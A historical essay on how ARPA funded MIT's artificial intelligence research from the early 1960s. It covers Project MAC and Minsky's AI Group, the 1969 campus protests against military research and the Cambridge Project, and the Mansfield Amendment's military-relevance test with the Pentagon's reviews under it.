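# ARPA and DARPA Funding of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory: From Open Funding to Mission-Directed Research

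## How did ARPA pay for AI research at MIT in the 1960s, and what did it ask in return?

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has had an artificial intelligence research group since the late 1950s. From 1963, most of the group's money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The US Defense Department had set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to run long-range, high-risk research outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. (The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA.) In the 1960s, ARPA gave MIT large sums for years at a time and mostly let the researchers decide how to spend the money. By the late 1970s, it wanted work with a stated military use. Between those periods, protesters opposed military research on campus, a 1969 law called the Mansfield Amendment required military relevance, and the agency gained managers with firmer ideas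 about results.

The most important people at the start were Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, young mathematicians at MIT who wanted to make machines reason, and J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who became the first head of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). IPTO paid for computing research from 1962 on. Licklider worked within a Pentagon budget that sorted research by type. Category 6.1 was basic research, and category 6.2 was exploratory development, which was aimed at a military problem but stopped short of a particular weapon or system. AI could plausibly fit either category. A program that picks out objects in a picture is basic science, and with some optimism it is also a first step toward a machine that reads reconnaissance photographs.

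### A room, two programmers and a keypunch

The armed services were funding AI research at MIT before ARPA took an interest. The money came through MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which they supported under a joint contract. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky met the laboratory's director, Jerome Wiesner, in a hallway and told him they wanted an AI laboratory. Wiesner asked what they needed, and they requested a room, two programmers and a keypunch (a machine that punched programs onto cards). Wiesner also offered six graduate students, because his laboratory had agreed to support six mathematicians and didn't know what to do with them.

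Other accounts give different terms. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) adds a secretary to the list and reports that the two professors agreed in return to supervise some of the six students. Joel Moses, who joined the group as a graduate student, remembered that the director asked how much they needed, they said $50,000, and he said OK. His story appears in *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a history that four MIT students wrote for a course. It is a rough draft, but the students interviewed many of the participants and used memos from the MIT archives, and most of the claims that can be checked are accurate.

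The date is less certain. The National Research Council gives September 1957, McCarthy said 1958, and Minsky said "around 1958". Chiou and colleagues give 1959, although their own source, Moses, thought it was about 1958. The best guess is probably 1958, but everyone was remembering a corridor conversation decades later. Nobody remembered a written proposal or any discussion of what the military would get in return.

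### From Licklider's office to the AI Group

Licklider arrived at the Pentagon in October 1962. He told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that he found a budget of about $14 million, with seven or nine million (he could not remember which) already committed to one contractor, the System Development Corporation, which had written software for the Air Force's air-defense network. He had what he called a back-of-the-envelope plan to spend the rest on about ten laboratories. Each needed a computer and people to run it, so he wanted every laboratory to get at least roughly $300,000, and at least one to get well over a million. He wanted to commit the money quickly, for three years at a time, so that nobody could take it back after he left.

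MIT was the obvious place for the large project. Licklider had taught there, and he had hired both Minsky and McCarthy as consultants when he worked at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge. Since 1961 an MIT faculty committee had been asking for a large time-sharing computer, but there was no money for it. Such a computer switches among many users so fast that each seems to have it to himself. AI researchers badly wanted one. Programmers ordinarily handed in a deck of cards and came back later for the printout, but the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer told Chiou and colleagues that AI programmers needed a dozen interactions an hour instead of one a day. McCarthy, tired of waiting, left for Stanford in 1962.

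Licklider then suggested to Robert Fano, a professor at the electronics laboratory, that he start a large computing laboratory. Accounts differ on how hard he pushed. McCarthy told Aspray he had heard that Licklider "virtually forced" the project on MIT, but that Fano described a more equal arrangement. Licklider's own account falls between the two. Fano wrote the proposal after two or three long talks with Licklider, who had definite conditions. Licklider needed the proposal to be good because this would be his first award and other people would read it. He wanted it to include time-sharing and interactive computing, a summer study to bring in researchers from elsewhere, and assurance that good people would do the work. MIT could choose most of the projects, but he told Aspray and Norberg that "there's got to be artificial intelligence".

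ARPA issued an order for the research, and another military office turned the order into a contract and assigned someone to see that the progress reports came in. For MIT that office was the Office of Naval Research, which in 1963 awarded a contract with initial funding of $2.2 million. The contract paid for Project MAC, a name that stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multiple-access computer". Fano called it a project rather than a laboratory so that professors could join without leaving the laboratories they already belonged to. Project MAC passed a third of its budget to Minsky's AI Group. ARPA usually let a project's director divide the money as he liked, but according to Chiou and colleagues it guaranteed the AI Group's third. On paper, then, Minsky did not have to compete for funds with others in Project MAC.

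### How much money it was

The National Research Council puts Project MAC's budget at $2.3 million a year and the AI share at roughly one third, or about $770,000. Minsky gave a higher figure in an interview for the Academy of Achievement, saying that Licklider "decided he would give me a million dollars a year" and that it took a while to work up to spending it because there were so few people to hire. The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) also mentions $1 million for AI through Project MAC, without specifying the period.

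These figures are more consistent than they seem. Project MAC received a total of about $25 million between 1963 and 1970. That averages $3.1 to $3.6 million a year over seven or eight years, so the later budgets must have been well above the early $2.3 million. A third of the average would be $1.0 to $1.2 million. Most likely, the group started at around $750,000 a year and passed $1 million later in the decade, and Minsky rounded. He also kept some older funding when he joined. Nobody has shown that the group received a third of the budget every year, and there is some reason to think that share came under pressure. The $1 million figure given without a time period makes sense only as an annual amount, because as a total for the whole project it would be one twenty-fifth of the money.

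If the group's earlier support was $50,000, ARPA's money was roughly fifteen or twenty times as much. Chiou and colleagues write that it exceeded the earlier support by two orders of magnitude, but a hundred times $50,000 is $5 million, more than twice the annual budget of the whole project.

Minsky's AI Group accounted for a small part of IPTO's budget. That budget was $15 million in 1965, only slightly more than the $14 million Licklider remembered from 1962. At $2.3 million a year, Project MAC would have taken about 15 percent of it, and the AI Group about 5 percent.

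### Why the strings were few

IPTO's program managers decided which proposals to fund without sending them to outside experts for review. According to the National Research Council, a manager's budget usually needed approval only from the directors of IPTO and ARPA. Most of the managers were researchers who knew the field and planned to return to it after a short period in Washington. Awards often ran for several years, long enough for a graduate student to count on support through a doctorate.

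McCarthy's experience shows how personal the process was. When he applied to Licklider for money at Stanford, Licklider hesitated because the two had been too close at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider never did, but he eventually gave McCarthy a small contract. After that, McCarthy told Aspray, ARPA "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He would submit a detailed proposal, the contract would contain a very short statement of work, and ARPA would pay less than he had asked for without telling him what to drop. McCarthy was describing Stanford, but Minsky remembered much the same at MIT.

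The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science, used peer review, which suited single investigators better than large teams, and had to consider spreading its money around the country. ARPA had neither constraint. NSF was also short of money for computing research itself. In 1967 its new Office of Computing Activities had $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to institutional support, chiefly university computing services. That left $1.5 million for the office's other work nationwide, while Minsky's group alone was getting more than half that amount from ARPA.

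The research also had a military justification, which was real but very loose. The Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, the systems by which commanders learn what is happening and issue orders. A 1961 study for the Pentagon had already listed basic research on pattern perception, problem solving and learning among the things that might help. Licklider argued that command and control was fundamentally a problem of people working with computers. He told Aspray and Norberg that no commander could run a battle on machines that made him stop and write a program during the fighting. Once his superiors accepted that argument, nearly anything that made computers more capable or easier to use could be justified as command and control research. On this basis, IPTO paid for work on language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, graphics and hand-eye coordination in robots.

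Licklider seems to have sincerely believed that soldiers, businessmen and scientists needed the same computers in broad terms, though he thought their needs differed in the details. His example was a program that could do the work of a Morse code operator. Academics would be interested in the theory and the military would want a program that worked, and one project could satisfy both if somebody built in both aims. He did not stay long enough to do that. He said of his first two years, "I did not feel much pressure to make a military case for anything."

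Licklider also kept pressure away from the researchers, and MIT's freedom depended a good deal on his willingness to do so. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was busy with missile defense and left him alone, which Licklider called "benign neglect". When an official in the Secretary of Defense's office had a subordinate draft a letter questioning the value of the program, Licklider persuaded the subordinate to drop it. Another official wanted him to connect a terminal to 24 separate inventory databases, and he avoided doing that too.

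ARPA wanted progress reports, though the Office of Naval Research was the one that followed up on them. It also wanted its researchers to meet and argue. The Project MAC summer study of 1963 drew 57 people from universities, industry and government, many of them for the full six weeks, and IPTO later held annual meetings where its contractors presented their results. Licklider also wanted what he called "a lot of help", meaning that MIT people should visit other contractors and spend time thinking about where the field was going, but he preferred to leave that out of the written proposal. These requests all served to build up a field of research, and none committed Minsky to deliver a particular machine by a particular date.

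### What the group did with its freedom

Minsky ran the group with McCarthy at first and then with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked on child development with Jean Piaget. Neither Minsky nor Papert liked administration. Minsky produced the funding proposals and reports, but Chiou and colleagues say he didn't know the group's budget, which he left to Russell Noftsker, an engineer. Minsky supervised graduate students only through occasional meetings. In the Academy of Achievement interview, he said he would "do both" projects and never had to choose between them, as most managers do.

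Minsky's graduate students worked on vision, robotics and language. He also had a group of very young programmers who called themselves hackers, many of whom came from a student model railroad club. Gerald Sussman, later an MIT professor, wandered in as an undergraduate and began using a computer without asking. Minsky found him, asked what he was doing, and offered to pay him for it. While still a freshman, Sussman sat on the committee that chose a supplier for a new computer memory. The memory eventually cost $400,000, about half a year's ARPA funding at the early rate.

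The clearest example of this freedom is the group's own time-sharing system. Project MAC was mainly working on Multics, an ambitious time-sharing system that MIT was building with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. By 1967 Minsky could see that Multics would be late and that existing systems could not control his robots and cameras. The hackers hated time-sharing because they were used to having a machine to themselves. One reportedly threatened to destroy the computer, and Edward Fredkin needed months to persuade their informal leader, Richard Greenblatt, to accept the idea. Fredkin settled the matter by promising that a single user could still have the whole machine late at night.

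Greenblatt and Stewart Nelson then wrote the core of the system in a few weeks. They called it the Incompatible Timesharing System, a joke on MIT's earlier Compatible Time-Sharing System. It had no passwords, and anyone could read or change anyone else's files. By the hackers' account, it ran for months without stopping, on unreliable hardware. Fernando Corbató, who led the Multics work, called it "in effect, a clubhouse system". Through the same contract, ARPA was paying for Multics and supporting a group that had decided not to wait for it and had built a rival on the same floor. The hackers did not have to submit a proposal for their system or tell their superiors about it.

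It is hard to call this a waste. The group used the system in its research for many years, and Multics was not ready when the group needed it. But a few people in one building made the decision on their own judgment, and no outsider was in a position to question it.

### What the arrangement cost

The most obvious disadvantage of ARPA's AI funding was to researchers elsewhere, because the money went to a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. The National Research Council credits this with giving those groups the size and stability to make real advances, but notes that their graduates could not expect the same support if they took the same research to another university. The Council sees a benefit here as well, since those graduates carried ARPA's methods into civilian work. Licklider admitted to Aspray and Norberg that his budget gave others a reason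 to refuse the Office of Naval Research more money for computing, since ARPA had so much money that they could leave the work to it.

A second drawback was the lack of outside scrutiny. The people giving the money and the people spending it were often friends, teachers and students. In his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* of the laboratory's early memos, Minsky calls Licklider his friend and former teacher, and describes Licklider's successors, among them Ivan Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, as "recent former students of ours". Roberts later gave IPTO a formal AI program, and Licklider went on to direct Project MAC. Someone outside this circle who thought MIT was on the wrong track had no regular way to tell anyone who controlled the money. The people inside it were very able, though, and a reviewer who knows the work well may judge it better than a committee of strangers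 would.

The group was also careless about writing things down. Minsky recalled that "project after project left no written trace at all", including eyeglasses with tiny screens that projected solid images in front of the wearer. Chiou and colleagues found only one thesis, from 1976, on all the systems the hackers had built. ARPA would have had trouble finding out what its funding had produced, but in the 1960s it rarely asked. Minsky was plainly happy with that, and wrote that for an entire decade the group pursued "without compromise the scientific directions we thought were best".

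### The split of 1970

The AI Group left Project MAC in 1970 and became the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It left for several reasons. The two sides had never had much in common, since most of Project MAC wanted to build reliable computing for large numbers of people and Minsky wanted to understand intelligence. Once the group had its own time-sharing system, it no longer needed the project's computers. It was also short of space. In a 1970 memo, Minsky complained that another group had taken large areas "well in advance of their needs" while his own faced "self-inundation".

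Money was the other grievance. Saltzer remembered Multics "soaking up all of the money" in the late 1960s, while the AI researchers had trouble getting any. If he was right, the AI group did not get the full benefit of its guaranteed third. Minsky also thought that Project MAC was slow to pass on what it owed him. In a memo to Licklider, by then the project's director, he wrote that without an agreement "we shall request ARPA to dissociate us and our funds from MAC". Chiou and colleagues place this memo after the decision to separate, so it cannot have caused the split, though its wording suggests that the financial terms were still unsettled. It also shows that Minsky expected ARPA to side with him against his own university's project.

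The AI group also had a financial reason to want independence. ARPA usually gave a laboratory one large sum and let its director divide it. As a separate laboratory, the group could write its own proposal and keep all the money for AI, instead of receiving a share of Project MAC's funding. Patrick Winston, then a graduate researcher in the group, said that the students "hardly even noticed" the change. They had the same rooms, machines and sponsor as before, but their laboratory now dealt directly with ARPA.

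## What did Vietnam-era protesters at MIT oppose, and did the AI researchers come into it?

In the year before the AI Group left Project MAC, a growing number of MIT students wanted the university to stop doing military research, by which they mostly meant weapons work. MIT ran two large "special laboratories" for defense research: the Instrumentation Laboratory, or I-Lab, which designed missile guidance systems, and Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on radar and missile defense. The Defense Department also funded Minsky's group, but the protesters did not name it in the demands they published in November 1969. The group was still drawn into the dispute by a social science project that grew out of Project MAC and by a small march that reached the group's door.

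### March 4, 1969

In the fall of 1968, MIT students and Boston antiwar groups sheltered a soldier who had walked away from his post for about a month, until his arrest. This stirred up a previously quiet student body, according to Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review of a book of speeches given the following March. A new, mostly student group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), drew up a petition urging students and professors to abandon weapons research and work on social problems, and planned a one-day "research strike".

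Many professors lost enthusiasm once national newspapers covered the story. They thought a strike was naive, and it seemed aimed at their employer as much as at the government. So they founded the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of talks on science and its responsibilities. Students could attend the talks or strike. Many of the faculty speakers wanted MIT to give up its military research or convert it to civilian projects.

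### The Cambridge Project

That same month, MIT asked ARPA for $7.69 million over five years for the Cambridge Project, at first called Project CAM, which would apply computers to social science. It would give social scientists the kind of time-sharing that Project MAC had developed, and better programs for statistics, modeling and text analysis.

The Cambridge Project was closely linked to Project MAC. Licklider, who was running Project MAC, was the principal investigator, and he had planned the Cambridge Project with Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist. It would begin on an IBM 7094 computer that Project MAC had outgrown. According to Bruck's Harvard Crimson article, *The Cambridge Project*, this suited both MIT, which needed someone to pay for the machine, and ARPA's behavioral science office, which needed a success. Project Camelot, an Army study of the causes of revolution,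 had collapsed in 1965 after protests in Chile, and research on methods was much less likely to upset a foreign government.

In June 1969, ARPA awarded $1.51 million for the first year, according to Bruck, though The Harvard Crimson later put the 1969–70 figure at $1.3 million. Either amount was probably more than the AI Group was getting.

*Project CAM Exposed*, an unsigned pamphlet from the spring of 1969, gives the critics' case at length, largely by quoting MIT's own proposal. The proposal said the project might help with research such as a study of when peasants' protests turn violent. The data the project might use included interviews with Viet Cong and "data on youth movements". The pamphlet concluded that the research would help Washington suppress popular movements abroad and manage people at home. Licklider had told SACC members that he was only proposing to develop computer techniques.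 The pamphlet replied that the proposal justified the techniques by what the Pentagon could learn with them, and that the people who wrote the proposal either meant this or were lying to their sponsor.

A third possibility is that they were exaggerating, as people do in grant proposals. Lennihan (1971), in *Social Science for Social Control?*, looked at the project two years later and found that almost none of the research cited in the proposal had been done under the project. Some of it had ended before the project began, and some researchers had objected to the Pentagon's money or had never meant to take part. The project was still spending about $1.5 million a year. Harvard's faculty had voted not to join as an institution but had let individual professors take part, a distinction Lennihan thought made little practical difference.

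The pamphlet ended with an appeal to people working in the "nice labs" at Technology Square, the office complex that housed Project MAC and the AI Group. The writer had visited and was disturbed by how little most of the staff knew about the politics of their project: "Who's funding it, and why?" The appeal is the nearest thing to a direct challenge to the AI researchers in that year's protest literature, but it seems to be addressed to everyone in the building. The writer asked them to think and to talk to their bosses, and didn't ask anyone to shut the laboratories.

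### The November Actions

By the fall, some of the protesters had lost patience with talks. The November Action Coalition, made up of about 25 radical groups from around Boston, planned several days of disruption at MIT. A spokesman told the Crimson that the aim was to raise the cost of the war to MIT and the government. As Magalif, in *NAC Members to Occupy M. I. T. Offices Tomorrow*, reported, the coalition demanded an end to seven projects:

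- the Cambridge Project
- the ComCom Project at MIT's Center for International Studies, in which Pool studied how news spreads in communist countries
- the International Communism Project, also at the center
- work at the I-Lab on MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets
- a stabilization system for helicopters, also at the I-Lab
- work at Lincoln Laboratory on the antiballistic missile, meant to shoot down incoming missiles
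- a Lincoln Laboratory radar that picks out moving targets

Neither Project MAC nor the AI Group was on the list. SACC endorsed the same demands but said change would not come through "the violent, though heroic, actions of a few".

The protesters seem to have chosen these projects more for their purpose than for their funding. If Pentagon money alone had been enough, Minsky's group would have been on the list too. And according to *Project CAM Exposed*, the Ford Foundation was by then paying for the MIT archive on international communism, which the CIA had once funded. The coalition's broader position, however, covered everyone at MIT, including the AI Group, though no one had singled that group out. The Old Mole, a radical newspaper, explained that the campaign was "against MIT as an institution", in a passage quoted in *Readings and photos from the student uprising at Chomsky’s university,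 MIT, 1967-1972* (2017).

The first day, November 4, was fairly tame. More than 1,000 people rallied in the rain. Sternhell's *1000 Protestors at M.I.T. Ask End to War Research* reported that MIT had already closed the Center for International Studies to keep the peace. The marchers had planned to occupy administrative offices but voted not to. Most of the votes against came from SACC members.

The next morning about 375 people linked arms and blocked the entrances to the I-Lab building where the main MIRV research took place. Professors pleaded with the protesters to leave. One professor, Jerome Lettvin, told them in tears that they had already won because they had closed the laboratory. At about nine o'clock, 200 to 300 riot police moved in, and they cleared the street within half an hour. Sternhell wrote in *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* that most of the police kept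 formation, but some Boston officers clubbed people who were already retreating. Fifteen demonstrators were hurt, none seriously, and the Cambridge police reported one arrest.

On November 6, some 300 people sat in the corridor outside the president's office for about three hours, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (1969). The paper also printed a letter in which Pool wrote that the ComCom Project, one of the seven projects the protesters wanted closed, was already finished.

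### What happened at Technology Square

Protesters marched on the AI Group in 1968 or 1969. This account comes from *Hackers* (Levy, 2010), a history first published in 1984 and based largely on the memories of people who were there. Some of the group's programmers also opposed the war. Brian Harvey organized demonstrations and told the group how little the protesters thought of the laboratory. At antiwar meetings he heard that computers at Technology Square were helping to run the war, and people got angry with him when he said it wasn't true.

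The group then heard that a march would end with a rally on its ninth floor. Russell Noftsker, the administrator, was afraid that someone would blow up the computer. He replaced the glass in the doors with steel plates and covered the steel with wood to make it look less like a barricade. He added half-inch bulletproof Plexiglas beside the doors so that people inside could see who was asking to come in. For several days he admitted only people on an approved list, and on the day of the march he handed out about forty cameras for photographing the demonstrators. Some of the programmers rigged the elevators so that they would not go straight to the ninth floor.

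Twenty or thirty people came, stood outside for a while and left. The laboratory, whose programmers had refused to put passwords on their computer, afterward dropped the lists but kept the locks.

Levy appears to be the only source for this account, and the size of the crowd is Noftsker's estimate. Sternhell and The Tech mention no march to Technology Square in their reports of the November Actions, so the march may have been a separate event. Noftsker's fear had some basis, though the worst attacks on university computers came later. University of Wisconsin's *A certain danger lurks there* mentions that in 1970 activists destroyed a mainframe at Wisconsin and others nearly blew one up with napalm at New York University.

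It is unclear whether a second march reached the AI researchers' building. In April 1970, about 1,500 people marched through Cambridge in support of Bobby Seale, a Black Panther leader then facing trial. The Harvard Crimson's *The Word From the Soundtruck* reports that marchers threw rocks through MIT windows at "Tech Square", where the organizers had first said the march would end. But they marched along Massachusetts Avenue, and the AI researchers' building was not on that route, so the reporter may have meant a different part of MIT.

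### The argument over the money

According to Levy, almost nobody in the AI Group thought ARPA's money was dirty. They usually defended it by saying that ARPA had never asked for a military application. Richard Greenblatt, who had helped write the group's time-sharing system, said that although the money came from the Defense Department, "it was not military". Good evidence supports the factual part of this defense. Licklider had felt little pressure to make a military case, and Robert Taylor, who ran IPTO in the late 1960s, later admitted to diverting money from mission-oriented projects into pure computer science.

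Minsky went further and argued that the Pentagon was a better patron than a civilian department. He told Levy that research funded by an education or commerce department would lead to "thought control", whereas "the military people make no bones about what they want". He said ARPA wanted the country to have people who were good at defense technology: "In case we ever needed it, we'd have it." Minsky thus agreed with the protesters that ARPA was paying for a stock of skills that the military could draw on later, but disagreed with them about whether that was bad.

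Pool argued that the work was open. In his letter to The Tech, he said he had taken up ComCom out of his own academic interest, and that both communist and anticommunist organizations had used the results. The Cambridge Project also promised to accept no classified research and to share its methods with any competent investigator. Pool compared those methods to taking an average, which a student protester can do as easily as a general.

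Lennihan answered that protesters didn't have computers. A published method mostly helps people with the machines, money and trained staff to use it, and in 1971 that meant the government and the researchers it paid. She also thought the radicals had attacked the wrong thing. They had dismissed the general techniques as a cover for studies of insurgency, but she thought the Pentagon would find those techniques most useful. For example, a program that picks out themes in documents could help a historian, but it could also sort intercepted conversations for the FBI.

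This seems to be the critics' best argument, and it applies to AI at least as well as to social science. It doesn't depend on secrecy or on anyone at ARPA giving orders, and it puts less weight on the researcher's motives than either side usually did. But it applies to nearly any useful research, whoever pays for it, so it can't by itself show that taking the Pentagon's money made things worse.

To establish that, critics needed to show that the money changed what people worked on. There is little sign that it did in the AI Group of the 1960s. But a researcher could be free to choose among projects and still have only one well-funded sponsor. Bruck reported that everyone on the Cambridge Project would have preferred money from the National Science Foundation, which didn't have the money to give.

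Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, became one of the best-known critics of military computing, but his most famous attack on programmers was about compulsion and did not mention the Defense Department. The passage, which Levy quotes from Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes young men with "sunken glowing eyes" who work at their consoles until they nearly drop. Several of Minsky's programmers took it personally.

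In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Terry Winograd, who studied at MIT before moving to Stanford, described his part in getting money from IPTO. By the mid-1980s, according to Asia Times' *The NSA does the 1980s* (2014), he was arguing that the field would have made "much more progress" if DARPA had been a civilian agency. His argument was about lost science rather than guilt, and it is hard to test because no civilian agency was offering comparable sums. Benjamin Kuipers, who took his doctorate at the MIT laboratory in 1977, refuses all military funding. Trinity News quotes him as granting that some of the research it pays for is "virtuous", but he thinks that only a complete refusal sends a clear message.

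The same dispute continues elsewhere. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 and argues that funding for basic AI research enlists academics in warfare. A report from the University of Michigan (2026) similarly criticizes the university's partnership with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and argues that security agencies pay for research that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect to use it one day.

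### What MIT gave up

MIT first responded to the November demands by saying it had to keep its commitments. One of its lawyers concluded that MIT had no right to end government research contracts on its own and could owe damages if it did. In October, an official had told The Tech that the two main MIRV contracts were due to run until September 1970 and December 1973.

The administration had already appointed a panel to review the special laboratories. The linguist Noam Chomsky and Jon Kabat, a leader of SACC, contributed to its final report, which recommended in October 1969 a better balance between military and civilian work. In 1970 MIT went further and announced it would give up the I-Lab, by then renamed the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. Bunk's reviewer doubts that the March 4 speeches had much to do with this decision, and says the administration began to consider giving up the lab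 seriously only after students tried to storm the building. Draper became an independent company in 1973 and continued to design missile guidance, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

Jerome Wiesner, who had given Minsky and McCarthy their first room, was MIT's provost during the protests and later its president. He had long argued for slowing the arms race, but he thought some military research had to continue. In an article reproduced by Science and Revolution (2018), he said that anyone doing defense research "should do it as well as you can".

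None of this affected the AI researchers. The review covered the special laboratories, and Minsky's group was an ordinary part of the campus. When the student assembly debated a limit on military work that November, the wording came from a resolution of MIT's governing board and applied to systems "intended for operational deployment as weapons". That rule would have allowed a program that stacked blocks, whoever paid for it. Minsky and Papert (1973) were still asking ARPA for money in June 1973, in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, and the Office of Naval Research still oversaw the contract.

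## What did the Mansfield Amendment require, and what did it change?

The Mansfield Amendment placed a new condition on the Pentagon's research budget for the year. It barred the Pentagon from spending the money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The U.S. Congress included it as Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became law two weeks after police cleared the street outside the I-Lab. The amendment is popularly named after Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader.

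Historians sometimes misquote the amendment's phrase "direct and apparent". The National Research Council's chapter on federal support for computing has "direct or apparent", although its chapter on AI has "and". The "and" meant that a project's military link had to be both close and easy to see, while "or" would have allowed a project whose military use was obvious but remote. Mansfield requested a review from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress. The GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) reports that an Army research office in North Carolina decided "apparent" meant a layman could understand the link.

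The law restricted the Defense Department and placed no duty on universities, so MIT could still study whatever it liked, and a civilian agency could still pay for it. The restriction covered only the money authorized by that act for the fiscal year from July 1969 to June 1970. Nearly five months of that year had already passed when the act became law. The research budget was about $7.2 billion, with $450 million for the defense agencies, including ARPA.

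### Mansfield's argument and the Pentagon's reply

Mansfield argued that civilian agencies should pay for general science and that the military should pay only for research it needed. This was already supposed to be government policy. A 1954 executive order had made the National Science Foundation increasingly responsible for general-purpose basic research and told other agencies to support only fields closely related to their missions. The House Appropriations Committee had also already objected in 1968 that some Pentagon studies had "little or no apparent application" to weapons or even to military matters.

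The Deputy Secretary of Defense described Section 203 as consistent with the department's long-standing policy, and the department said it had already moved some projects to other agencies. The policy did exist on paper, but GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, an audit of the Air Force's main office for university research, found that the office had no guidelines for applying it and interpreted relevance very broadly. When the Air Force reviewed the office's projects under the new law, it disqualified 115 of them, about a tenth, which is far more than it should have found if the old policy had been working.

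One project the auditors questioned was close to AI. The Air Force office had spent or committed $261,000 on the automatic analysis of English sentences, which might help computers index, condense or translate documents. It is unclear whether the Air Force dropped the project.

### How the Pentagon reviewed its research

In December 1969, the Deputy Secretary ordered project managers to write a statement for every project, new or existing, describing the research, its purpose and its direct and apparent relationship to at least one specific military function. The department would end any project that lacked such a relationship. The order covered basic research and exploratory development, the two budget categories that funded AI.

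The department never defined the test, however. A Pentagon official told GAO in April 1970 that there should be no specific criteria, so each reviewer used his own judgment. These were the results for basic research, as GAO reported them:

| | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
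| ARPA | about 400 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 |

The immediate savings were small. Only 220 of the 434 projects had fiscal 1970 money, and their $8.8 million was about 2 percent of that year's basic research funds. Most of it had already gone out or was paying for work in the military's own laboratories. The services canceled plans to spend the remaining $2.2 million. GAO pointed out that one year's figure understates the effect, because most of these projects had run for years and many would probably have continued.

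Reviewers often disagreed. In a group of 200 Navy physics projects, the scientific officers closest to the work rejected five, and their superiors eventually rejected 47. In Air Force astronomy, a review team rejected 88 projects, but a senior official restored 73 of them because he thought the team knew too little about possible uses in communications and surveillance.

Some of the rejected projects were easy to criticize. The Navy had studied diet and tooth decay for 14 years, and its reviewers doubted that most sailors served long enough to benefit. The Air Force had paid for a study of migrating whistling swans to keep aircraft from hitting them. But the Air Force also gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million. None of the rejected projects that GAO describes was in AI.

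Many other projects probably survived because their descriptions were rewritten. Officials told GAO that nearly any research could look relevant with "the proper phrases". The Navy gave its reviewers a category for projects whose titles or stated objectives failed the relevance test but "could be revised to meet the requirement". The law therefore had the most effect on fields that senior officials were willing to stop funding, since they could usually find a military use for a field they wanted to keep.

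### Why ARPA dropped nothing

ARPA wanted to keep all its research. It told its program managers orally to explain what the work was, which broad problem it belonged to, and at least one specific military application it might have. ARPA didn't require them to name a specific military function, though GAO thought both the law and the Deputy Secretary's order did.

GAO examined the statements for 15 ARPA projects in behavioral science and doubted several of them. It did not examine ARPA's AI projects in the same way. One of the doubtful projects was very probably MIT's Cambridge Project, which matches GAO's description of a joint effort at two universities. ARPA had provided about $4.1 million for the effort and planned to add $5.5 million. Those sums are larger than the ones newspapers reported for the Cambridge Project, so ARPA may have counted related work with it.

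ARPA's four-page statement for the Cambridge Project shows how loosely military relevance could be interpreted. ARPA claimed that the project's tools could help the military keep track of spare parts, work out why a few fighter pilots in Korea shot down many aircraft while others shot down none, or plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes to the enemy within several hours. GAO doubted the military relevance of the project, which protesters had attacked as too military. It replied that the project would produce general methods for military or nonmilitary problems, and that NSF might be a better sponsor.

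AI would have been no harder to defend, since Licklider's command-and-control argument already covered it.

ARPA's director gave Congress a different explanation for the agency's perfect score. He testified that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, looking for research that could make a large military difference, and had tried to redirect the rest toward defense. He said Section 203 repeated standards that ARPA already used and added "a matter of written record by project, down to the work level". The director had good reason to present his agency as ahead of the law, and the projects GAO questioned suggest that his earlier review was not very strict. Still, if he was even partly right, ARPA was asking for military relevance almost two years before Congress required it.

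### A looser law and a larger role for NSF

Congress relaxed the test in October 1970. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether one existed. The relationship no longer had to be direct or apparent, and the military function no longer had to be specific. Almost any computing research would probably pass this test if the Secretary wanted to fund it.

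In one respect the new rule was broader, because it applied to Defense Department money authorized by "this or any other Act" instead of a single year's budget. The amendment's strict wording was short-lived, but a weak relevance requirement lasted much longer. Half a century later, the *2020 US Code* had a similar rule limiting the department to research "of potential interest" to it.

Under a rule this loose, a project can be both basic research and part of a military program. Widder and colleagues found that Pentagon AI solicitations as late as 2023 still framed calls for basic research in terms of military aims. "Basic" describes how far the research is from a finished product, and a sponsor can have a use in mind long before a product exists.

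Congress endorsed Mansfield's larger aim in Section 205, but only as a recommendation that the government spend more on basic research and that NSF provide a larger share of the money. The administration had already asked for a bigger NSF budget for fiscal 1971, partly so that NSF could fund good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped.

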